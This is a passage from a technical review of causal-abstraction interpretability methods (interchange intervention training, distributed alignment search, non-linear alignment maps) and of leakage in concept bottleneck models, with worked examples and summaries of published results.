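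The test found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions on the unmodified models relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the known cases of the fourth kind of pathway, so it cannot rule out unusual combinations of individually normal values. There was also an exception in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of the wrong mechanism when Liu and Chen barred it from the main directions in the activations.

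### What changes when the weights are trained

When a network's weights are frozen, an intervention can only use pathways that already exist. Interchange intervention training (IIT) changes the weights so that the network gives correct outputs when some of its activations are swapped for those from another input. This training could therefore create a pathway that works only under such swaps, while ordinary inputs continue to use a different one.

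The network that adds x, y and z can illustrate this. Suppose that the aligned unit a holds x + y, an unaligned unit u holds a second copy, another unit holds z, and the network outputs

u + z + ReLU(a − u) − ReLU(u − a)

On every ordinary input, a and u are equal, so both ReLU units are zero and x + y reaches the output through u. After a swap, the ReLU units add the difference between a and u. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping a gives 3 + 3 + 6 − 0 = 12, which is correct. Swapping u alone gives 9 + 3 + 0 − 6 = 6, which is also correct. Both IIA and strict IIA are therefore 100%.

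Holding the two ReLU units at zero, their only value on ordinary inputs, reveals the arrangement. Every ordinary answer is still right, but swapping *a* no longer has any effect, and swapping *u* now changes the answer to 12.

In defense of the high-level model, the formula simplifies to a + z, so a does control the intact network's output. That may be all that someone who wants to edit the network needs. But it is still wrong to say that ordinary answers depend on the signal passing through a rather than u, and someone who relied on that claim might be surprised if later training damaged the ReLU units.

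The claim that IIT would produce something like this is an inference, not an experimental finding. One reason to doubt it is that using *a* directly would be simpler. The risk seems greater when IIT starts from a network that already solves the task, as with BERT, because adding a correction for swapped states may then take less change than rerouting the computation.

The nearest test is *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), which trained on edited states for a different purpose. It fine-tuned seven language models to report when someone had added a vector for a concept, such as "London", to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the additions for concepts it had not seen in training, and in the main experiment no model gave a false alarm on clean inputs. Training on both edited and unedited states can therefore produce a response that appears only after an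 edit. But these models were explicitly trained to respond differently to the two, while IIT trains a network to follow the same program in both cases. In the model analysed most closely, the fine-tuning also seemed to redirect a transformation that the original model already had, rather than create a new pathway.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence with the counterfactual latent loss. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) had introduced this loss to compare two networks when researchers cannot intervene on one of them. For each swap, the researcher works out which variable values the edited state should have, finds natural states with those values, and averages them. The loss is

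L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

where ĥ is the state after the swap, h* is the average, and cos measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In their experiments the network stays frozen, and training changes only the alignment map.

The researchers first added the loss to DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model. When the loss had a small weight, it reduced divergence without lowering IIA. The data set contained few natural states with the right combinations of values, so they had to generate a suitable input for each swap.

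They also tested a modified loss that compares only the coordinates aligned with each variable. They used artificial activation vectors with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates, and a small network that sorted the vectors into ten classes. Maps trained with the usual DAS loss had a divergence of 0.032 along the meaningful coordinates and an IIA of 99.7%. Maps trained with only the modified loss had a divergence of 0.007 and an IIA of 99.88%, and these maps also worked better on new classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, higher divergence during training correlated with lower IIA on the new classes and accounted for about 73% of the variation in that IIA.

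The loss reduces divergence, and in a simple setting it produces maps that generalise better. But as Grant and colleagues acknowledge, it does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Liu and Chen's results are another reason for caution, because the harmful swaps in their pronoun task were not the most divergent ones. Averaging can also fail, as in the ReLU circuit, where the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit assigns to class B.

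### Whether the same idea could constrain IIT

Adding the original loss to IIT would penalize the network with the spare copy of x + y. After the swap, a, u and z are 9, 3 and 3, while in a natural state with the same variable values they are 9, 9 and 3. The squared distance between the two states is 36, and the network could reduce it by removing the copy in u. The modified loss would not penalize the copy, because it compares only the aligned unit, a, which is 9 in both states.

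But IIT also lets the network reduce the penalty without really changing its computation, which a frozen network can't do. The network could store u at a hundredth of its size and have the next layer multiply it by 100, which would cut the squared distance from 36 to 0.0036.

Penalising differences in later layers may be more effective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted sparse autoencoders into a frozen GPT-2 small. When they trained an autoencoder only to preserve the model's outputs, the activations in later layers moved much further from their original values than with a standard autoencoder, which suggests that the model was computing similar outputs in a different way. Adding a penalty for changes in the later activations largely corrected this, and the outputs remained about as accurate.

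Liu and Chen tried a similar penalty while training DAS on GPT-2 with planted pathways. For the three easily detected kinds of pathway in the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

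In the adding network, this kind of penalty would apply to the two ReLU units, because they are active only after swaps. It would probably have to measure each unit against its normal variation, or the network could again avoid the penalty by shrinking the numbers. Both experiments kept the model frozen, so we don't yet know how well the penalty would work with IIT.

A stronger objection is that IIT sometimes needs unnatural states. In the pointer task, the most helpful swaps put digits in corners where they never appeared in the training images. Those images therefore provided no natural state to use as a target, so the counterfactual latent loss could not apply to these swaps. Grant and colleagues likewise note that a researcher may push activations in a direction that should have no effect, to check that it has none.

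Requiring every swapped state to look natural would therefore be a mistake. A more useful check on a network trained with IIT would be to restrict its later units to their normal ranges and see whether the swaps still work. The InterpBench networks are small enough that researchers could run this check on all 86. A large drop in IIA would be the first direct evidence that training on swaps creates a separate route for swapped states.

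## Perfect alignments in untrained networks

IIT's main weakness is that it can change the network to fit the program. Searching a frozen network cannot do this, but the search still adjusts the alignment map that re-expresses the activations, and a flexible enough map can supply structure that the network lacks. Researchers have used such maps to get perfect IIA from untrained language models with random weights.

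### How distributed alignment search works

Early searches gave each variable its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which can also find variables that share neurons.

The paper's running example is a different network for the "p and q" task. The hidden units compute

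h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the network answers True when their sum exceeds 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Suppose a researcher aligns h₁ with p and h₂ with q, takes (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, and swaps h₁. The program now has two true values, but the network adds 0.60 and 0.94 and answers False.

The alignment is at fault. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives two coordinates that equal p and q. If the researcher swaps the coordinate for p and rotates forward again, the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers True. With the rotation, all 32 swaps succeed, up from 30.

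DAS finds such rotations by gradient descent. If a layer's activations are h_b on the base and h_s on the source, the edited activations are

h* = R⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_b + m ⊙ Rh_s )

where R is a rotation matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The list m has a 1 for each new coordinate aligned with the variable and a 0 for every other coordinate. The later layers then continue from h*. The loss is

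L(R) = Σ Loss( C(b, V ← s), N(b, h ← h*) )

This is the IIT loss, except that training changes R and keeps the weights fixed. The researcher chooses only the layer and the number of coordinates to swap.

The main test was the hierarchical equality task. A network receives two pairs of objects and should answer True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, as in (A, A, B, B) or (A, B, C, D). The table gives the IIA of the best of three rotations for a small network that solved the task perfectly. The researchers computed these scores on the same swaps they used to fit the rotations, and chance is about 50%.

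| What the program's variables record | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| Which object comes first | 52 | 53 | 51 |

A search over groups of neurons in layer 1 reached only 60% for the program in the top row. The table therefore looks like good evidence that the network has compared each pair by layer 1, and that this can be found with rotations but not with single neurons.

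The researchers also checked whether a block of rotated coordinates held a relation between items or only the items themselves, by searching for a smaller variable inside the block. In the equality network, they could not find the first object inside the block for "the first pair matches". In BERT, after training on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", one block gave an IIA of 100% for whether the first word entails the second, but part of that block gave 98% for the identity of the first word alone. The block apparently held the two words separately, so a perfect IIA for a relation did not mean that the network had already computed the relation there.

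### Any algorithm for the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which Denis Sutter wrote with three others, allows the map to be any invertible function. Its main theorem has five assumptions:

- It is possible to number all the inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation pattern that makes the later layers give it.
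- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task can be aligned with the network so that every interchange intervention succeeds. The researchers consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, but concede that the third can fail when a language model's vocabulary is very large.

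The proof constructs a map that acts as a lookup table of the program's answers. Suppose a network adds three digits, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). The map assigns every input a different number in every new coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies (4, 5, 7) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). This is enough to work out any program's answer, which is 12 if its variable is x + y, or 13 if its variable is y + z. The inverse map then sends this combination to an activation pattern that makes the later layers output the required number.

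Testing such a map on more inputs would not reveal the problem, because the map works on all of them. Only a further assumption can rule out such maps, as with the disentanglement theorem. One candidate is a limit on divergent states, since every swap in the proof that creates a new combination produces a divergent state. This happens because the map is one-to-one and the natural states already have their own codes.

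### Experiments with random weights

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so the researchers tried to train one. They used reversible networks, which are invertible by design, and made them more powerful by adding layers.

On hierarchical equality, these maps gave a nearly perfect IIA at all three layers, both for the program that compares each pair and for the one that compares only the first. The fall in IIA from layer 1 to layer 3 in the table above therefore reflects the limits of rotations, and the information may still be there in a form that a rotation can't isolate. IIA for the program that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small for this program, since the object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations.

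They then tried networks with random weights, and the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. The original DAS paper had run a similar check with rotations. The rotations did not raise IIA in small random networks, but they did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Even linear maps can therefore find some alignment in an untrained network if it is wide enough.

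The language-model experiments used indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. The program uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The researchers tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task in ordinary training, but all four reached a perfect IIA with random weights.

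As training progressed, simpler maps reached a high IIA. The largest model started to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while one- and two-layer maps reached it only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

The untrained models violate the theorem's last assumption, so these results go beyond what it proves. The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. When the researchers used different names for fitting and testing, IIA was low. With the same names in both sets, the maps did well on unseen sentences, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the failure on new names.

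The researchers call the choice of which maps to allow the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but allowing any map can make almost any program fit. They lean towards linear maps because linear scores closely match model accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

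### Parallel pathways and rival programs

Rotations can also mislead in trained networks, when a swap succeeds through a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and others, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose h₁ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, but later layers don't use it. Another unit, h₂, is 0 on every input. A third, h₃, is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the network produces a plural verb when h₃ + 4h₂ is positive. Since h₂ is always 0 on ordinary inputs, h₃ alone determines the verb. Now suppose we rotate h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees and swap only the coordinate (h₁ + h₂)/√2 from a plural source into a singular base. Both h₁ and h₂ become 0.5, so h₃ + 4h₂ becomes −1 + 2 = 1 and the verb changes to plural. The opposite swap sets h₂ to −0.5 and makes a plural verb singular.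 IIA is 100%, although the swapped coordinate combines a unit that later layers don't use with one that is normally 0.

Wu and others replied in 2024 that such illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. (Atticus Geiger co-authored both papers.) The reply is persuasive for claims about controlling the network, but not for claims about how the network usually chooses a verb, because h₂ is 0 on every ordinary input.

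More expressive maps make this worse. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found that adding another linear map after the rotation made spurious pathways more likely. In one such pathway, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues add that a spurious match does not prove the intended feature is absent, since the model may store it non-linearly.

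Even without a learned map, the best program may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and others, showed that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several of its subspaces. For instance, a network might hold x, y and z in three units and add them all in one step. Swapping the units for x and y together always gives the same answer as swapping the first sum in a program that computes x + y first. Swapping the units for y and z together does the same for a program that computes y + z first. Both programs therefore have an IIA of 100%, although the network computes neither sum separately.

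Some of this variety is harmless. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues point out that one computation can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. For example, "gradient descent" and the name of a specific version of it can both be right. But the two adding programs differ in the order of their steps. The test for smaller variables, which revealed the pair of words in BERT, would also help here, because swapping x alone would show that the block stores x and y separately.

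### Explanation and generalisation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. Philosophers responded by requiring the causes inside the system to match those in the computation, but the theorem suggests this is not enough if the map between the two is unrestricted.

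They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality. One unit records whether the first pair matches and another records the final answer, but no unit compares the second pair separately. The two units agree exactly when the second pair matches, so a change of coordinates can produce a variable for the second comparison, although some interventions on it would require rewiring the circuit.

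Geiger and colleagues still accept that such a system implements the program, because the alignment shows how to control it. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child solves the equality task by comparing pairs, the same method should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. An alignment that relies on a representation unrelated to how the system works gives little reason to expect its predictions to hold on new inputs.

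The low scores on new names support this defence. But Geiger and colleagues also write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. This failure seems limited to the program that stores the first object, because the same type of map scored highly for the equality comparisons and for indirect object identification.

The other response is to restrict the map. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps, on the grounds that success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also limits how much its linear maps can magnify a signal. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, avoid learned rotations. They record how swapping each candidate part changes the network's output, then match these effects with those of swapping each variable in the program. The parts can be neurons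 or the main directions in which activations vary. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, the method came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS, so fitting a rotation added little there.

The harm done by such limits depends on how networks store variables. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences that way. Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence of more complex representations in language models, and recommend harder tasks and more expressive maps when simple methods fail. That seems reasonable if researchers also fit the same map to an untrained copy of the network and test it on unfamiliar content, such as new names. A high score on the untrained copy would suggest that the score came from the map rather than from anything the network had learned.

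*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for scores such as IIA that remain valid even if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. The method also requires the researcher to state which swaps the score covers, and this choice can greatly change the score. In one test, Asiaee merged the 512 hidden units of a digit classifier into 256 and compared the smaller network with the original under matching swaps. The two agreed in 98.4% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that certifying a score does not establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure, so an untrained Pythia model with a perfect IIA could still receive a very narrow interval near 100%.

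### Freedom in the map and freedom in the weights

IIT with a fixed alignment has no learned map, so it avoids this freedom. But it can change the weights on both sides of the swap, and those weights could in principle compute what a learned map would.

To see this, let F be the layers before the swap, G the layers after it, and φ an alignment map. Now build the map into the network:

F′ = φ ∘ F and G′ = G ∘ φ⁻¹

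On ordinary inputs, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the new network gives the same answers as the old one. Swapping plain coordinates between F′ and G′ has the same effect as swapping through the map did in the old network. So if IIA was 100% with the map, it is also 100% in the new network with a fixed alignment and no map.

Combined with the theorem, this raises a problem for IIT. Wherever the assumptions hold and extra layers can compute φ, there is a larger network that solves the task and has perfect IIA for any chosen program, while F and G still produce its ordinary answers. This is an inference from the theorem, and no published experiment shows that IIT produces such solutions. They would require a lot of spare capacity, and the real structure may well be easier to learn by gradient descent.

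The pointer network kept a high IIA on unseen combinations of digits and corners, while the learned maps for indirect object identification failed a comparable test with new names. The pointer network's result gives some reason for optimism, but it was due to the network's typed variables and so does not extend to IIT in general.

Even if a network really has the structure it was trained to have, we can learn little from it about ordinary networks. Researchers could probably train one network to add x, y and z by computing x + y first and another by computing y + z first, and both would reach a high IIA. The scores would show that the training worked in both networks, but not which sum, if either, a network would compute first without IIT.

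How much training has to change the network might be more informative. As the largest Pythia model learned its task, simpler maps became sufficient. Similarly, researchers could start from an ordinary trained network, apply IIT with several rival programs and measure how far the weights must move to reach the same IIA for each. If one program required a much smaller change than the others, that would be some evidence that the network was already close to it.

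## Concept bottlenecks: training for human correction, and the leakage problem

Concept bottleneck models use human labels to align units with concepts. Each unit in one layer stands for a human-named concept, and a person who sees that the network has predicted a concept incorrectly can enter the right value and get a new answer. The labels define what 0 and 1 mean, so they also fix how a unit encodes its concept, which IIT leaves open. But a unit can match its label on every input and still carry other information, which can interfere with a correction.

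### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divide a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input such as a knee X-ray into scores for concepts such as "bone spur". The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone. Almost any network can take this form if researchers give one of its layers exactly one unit per concept and have training examples with concept labels.

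Suppose f grades the severity of arthritis as

grade = 0.3 + 1.2 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing

and that g gives one X-ray a spur score of 0.9 and a narrowing score of 0.2. The grade is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.2 = 1.58. A radiologist notices that the "spur" is an artefact of the image and sets its score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.5. The correction changes what the network computes from, not the knee, so it can help even if spurs do not cause arthritis and merely accompany it.

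Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both learn together from the loss Σ [ L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_concept(g(x), c) ], where y is the right answer, c the true concepts and λ the weight on getting the concepts right.

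They tested the three models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of birds with 112 attributes. On the X-rays, all three predicted the grade about as well as an ordinary network, with typical errors of 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the joint model named the wrong species in 19.9% of cases, the other two in about 24%, and an ordinary network in 17.5%.

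Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when the researchers corrected all ten, presumably because its f had learned from true concept values. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1 got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts.

### How a correct label can mislead

Correcting a concept to its true value can make the prediction worse. Suppose the right grade is 1.2 for a spur plus 0.8 for a cyst, and no unit is labeled "cyst". Joint training could make the spur unit compute 0.6 × spur + 0.4 × cyst, and f could double it to get the right grade.

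| Knee | Spur unit | Grade | Grade after entering the true spur value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyst only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spur only | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "spur", the unit classifies every knee correctly, and every grade is correct too. But replacing the unit's scores with the true values makes two of the four grades wrong, because it erases the information the scores carried about the cyst. This problem, where a unit carries information that is not about its concept, is called leakage.

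Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training models on the same X-rays with only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of a single concept had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. Their concept units probably carried extra information, since a unit that held only its concept could hardly predict so much better than the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to those of the predictor given the true value.

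Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and the model should have done no better than 50%. They trained it sequentially, so g was trained without odd/even labels, but the model still got 69% right. A score such as 0.03 for "is a 4" reflects how far the image is from looking like a 4, and the two scores together give a lot of information about which digit it is.

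Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of this leakage, but not necessarily all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the yes-or-no answers to a modest number of meaningless, random questions can together capture a surprising amount about an image. Rounding also lowers accuracy when the concepts leave out something important, and researchers are then strongly tempted to let the scores leak.

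### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect the problem, as the spur unit shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the answer y with how much the true concept c does:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and the researchers average it over all concepts. If the four knees in the table are equally common, H(y) is 2 bits. The true spur label removes 1 bit and the leaky unit removes both, so the unit's CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about one another than the true ones do.

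In one experiment, Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models that both predicted every concept and answer correctly on artificial images of 3D shapes. When all the concepts were set to their true values, the first model was as accurate as a predictor trained on the true concepts. The second, whose concept loss had a tenth of the weight, was 67 percentage points less accurate. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost when concepts were set to their true values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

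Leakage rose when the researchers put little weight on the concepts, removed concepts that the task needed, used scores that could take any value, or made f too simple for the task. Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

Leakage scores are estimates, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its score depended on the type of classifier used to compute it. A model can also score low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.002 for an energy-based concept bottleneck that does this and 0.05 for an ordinary one, in a single training run of each.

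### Training on simulated corrections

If models respond poorly to corrections, an obvious remedy is to correct them during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, do this with a design called IntCEM. It builds on the concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept two vectors computed from the input, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The rest of the network receives the mixture

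p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p to 1 or 0 and so selects one of the vectors. Whatever else that vector holds about the image survives. In the knee example, v⁺ could hold "spur, and also a cyst", and entering the true spur value would do no damage.

An IntCEM training step starts by setting a random quarter of the concepts to their true values. A learned policy then chooses up to six more to correct, and the loss penalises wrong answers before and after these further corrections:

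L = L_pred + λ₁ × L_policy + λ₂ × L_concept

L_pred = (L_before + γᵀ × L_after) / (1 + γᵀ)

T is the number of further corrections and γ is usually 1.1, so a mistake after six further corrections counts 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77 times as much as a mistake before them. L_policy trains the policy to choose the concept whose correction would most increase the probability of the right answer, and L_concept keeps the concept predictions accurate.

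The next table compares IntCEM with CEM, which is already trained with some random corrections. Performance is accuracy for the bird and face tasks and AUROC for the digit tasks, all in percent. The leakage score measures how much better one concept's vector predicts the other concepts than that concept's true label would.

| Task | Performance, all concepts corrected: IntCEM / CEM | Leakage score: IntCEM / CEM |
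|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 99.5 / 96.7 | 31.0 / 28.3 |
| Digit sums, some concepts missing | 95.0 / 91.5 | 36.7 / 34.1 |
| Birds | 99.9 / 96.8 | 45.9 / 42.5 |
| Birds, most concepts missing | 96.5 / 91.5 | 38.8 / 42.1 |
| Celebrity faces | 70.0 / 48.1 | 50.9 / 40.6 |

IntCEM responded better to corrections on all five tasks and leaked more on four. The evidence for more leakage is weak, because the differences on both bird tasks are within the variation between training runs and Parisini and colleagues later found the leakage score unreliable. It was well above zero even for models with rounded concepts, which should not leak.

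The bird dataset with most concepts missing gives firmer evidence. An independent bottleneck, whose f had learned from the true concepts, reached only 69.5% with every concept corrected. That is roughly the accuracy those concepts support, so most of IntCEM's 27-point lead probably comes from other information in its vectors. In the same test, a joint model with unbounded single scores fell from 68.4% to 56.3% when half its concepts were corrected. Both IntCEM and the joint model seem to have leaked, but a correction overwrites the joint model's single scores while leaving the contents of IntCEM's vectors unchanged.

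Simulated corrections may also create their own kind of leakage. When a correction is right, the network always uses the vector that matches the concept's true value. Training can therefore lead g to put more information about the answer into that vector than into the other one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in CEMs on two of five data sets, mostly when corrections were frequent in training. When it occurs, a correction helps partly because the new vector contains more information about the answer than the one it replaces, and the person making the correction would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the concept.

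IntCEM also performed much worse after a handful of deliberately wrong corrections, whereas CEM was more robust. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected this, because every correction in training had been right. In a hospital, the model that benefits most from a doctor's corrections would also be the most vulnerable to a tired doctor's mistakes.

### Teaching an ordinary network to accept corrections

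A network does not need a bottleneck to respond to corrections. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with an ordinary trained network and a small set of examples with concept labels. They define its intervenability as the average fall in its loss after a correction:

E[ L(answer before, y) − L(answer after, y) ]

To make a correction, they first train a probe q to read the concepts from the activations z of one layer. Given the right concepts c′, they then search for new activations z′ that minimise

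λ × L_concept(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where d is the distance between the old and new activations. The result stays close to the original but reads as c′ to the probe. Fine-tuning adjusts the later layers so that they give the right answer from z′.

One of their tests involved predicting whether a chest X-ray showed any finding, using 13 attributes from radiologists' reports as the concepts. The probe could read the concepts from the ordinary network about as well as a concept bottleneck predicted them (average AUROC 0.743 and 0.744), but correcting them did not improve the network's predictions. After fine-tuning, corrections did help, and by more than in the concept bottleneck. Fine-tuning also slightly improved the network's AUROC without corrections, from 0.789 to 0.808. On artificial data with missing concepts, the fine-tuned network still performed better than concept bottlenecks, as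 ordinary networks do. Corrections worsened the predictions of a bottleneck added after training.

In the version that Laguna and colleagues tested, fine-tuning does not change the layers before the edit, so the activations z hold the same information as before. Fine-tuning improved the response to corrections by changing how the later layers use that information, without changing the leakage at z. Nothing restricts the later layers to the 13 concepts, so everything else in z can still affect the answer.

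A doctor can control the fine-tuned network by editing its concepts, but this does not explain the original network, which contained the concepts but did not respond to edits made by this method.

### The case for a visible side channel

The results so far suggest that leakage is hard to avoid when the concepts are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control where leakage goes instead of trying to eliminate it. On this account, leakage is benign if the representation keeps the information about the answer that the concepts miss, and if its information about each concept is in the part that a correction replaces.

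The proposed training adds the loss

L_int = L_answer( f(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y )

This resembles the IIT loss, except that the inserted values come from human labels rather than another run of the network. Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to a bird classifier with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones. The unnamed units form a side channel, which means information can reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. Without corrections, the classifier was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same concepts. It predicted the concepts about as well as that bottleneck did, and corrections improved its answers. Models of this type trained without the extra loss had largely ignored corrections.

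In a further experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with concept labels during training, but never trained them to predict the concepts. The units learned to predict the concepts anyway, with an average AUROC of about 0.81. The proposed explanation is that it is simpler for the network to store a concept where the corrections are made than somewhere else. This result is evidence against the worry that training on interventions always makes a network process edited states by a separate route, although other units could still have held copies of the concepts.

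The argument that the 500-unit model is as interpretable as a strict bottleneck is less convincing. It rests partly on the finding that, for each species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in both models. But many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. If every unit ranges from 0 to 1, five concepts with a weight of 1 each add at most 5 to a species' score, while 500 unnamed units with a weight of 0.05 each could add 25. The 26-point gain in accuracy shows that the unnamed units matter a great deal.

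Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse a bird's true species, which incomplete concepts cannot fully explain, with the model's answer, which they fully explain in a strict bottleneck, even when that answer is wrong.

The better argument for a side channel is that it doesn't mislabel the information it carries. Information about a cyst does less harm in a unit marked "unnamed" than in one marked "bone spur", because nobody will mistake it for information about a bone spur. If the channel is separate, researchers can also switch it off and measure how much of the output depends on it.

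Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to do this. They run a model normally, then again with the side channel's content replaced by something that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which both runs give the same answer. With 1,000 test inputs, the measured score is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, according to the bound they use. They report that leading models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, and that penalising the difference between the two runs reduces this reliance and makes corrections more effective.

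*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts the channel more simply, by randomly switching all of it off during training. The network learns to predict without the channel where possible, so the channel mainly helps with classes that the concepts cannot identify. Users can also switch the channel off.

Two problems can remain after the channel's share is measured. First, as Koh and colleagues had already pointed out, a side channel may also carry the named concepts. If the spur adds 0.7 to the grade through its own unit and 0.5 through the channel, setting the unit to 0 leaves the 0.5 in place. Second, the channel may make up for a weak f. For example, two concepts are enough to determine whether exactly one of them is present, but a linear f cannot compute this without help from the channel.

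The most serious gap is that the independence score ignores leakage inside the named units. If information about the cyst moves from the side channel back into the spur unit, the score rises to 100%, although the model has become more misleading. A penalty on the channel could even encourage this, since soft concept scores are the information's other route to the answer. Debot and Marra assume that researchers have dealt with leakage separately. CTL would detect the leakage in the spur unit, but it gave a near-perfect score to the energy-based model that did not use its concepts. Researchers therefore need to report both measures, and a model with a side channel probably also needs rounded concepts if it is not to mislead.

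### Concept bottlenecks and language models

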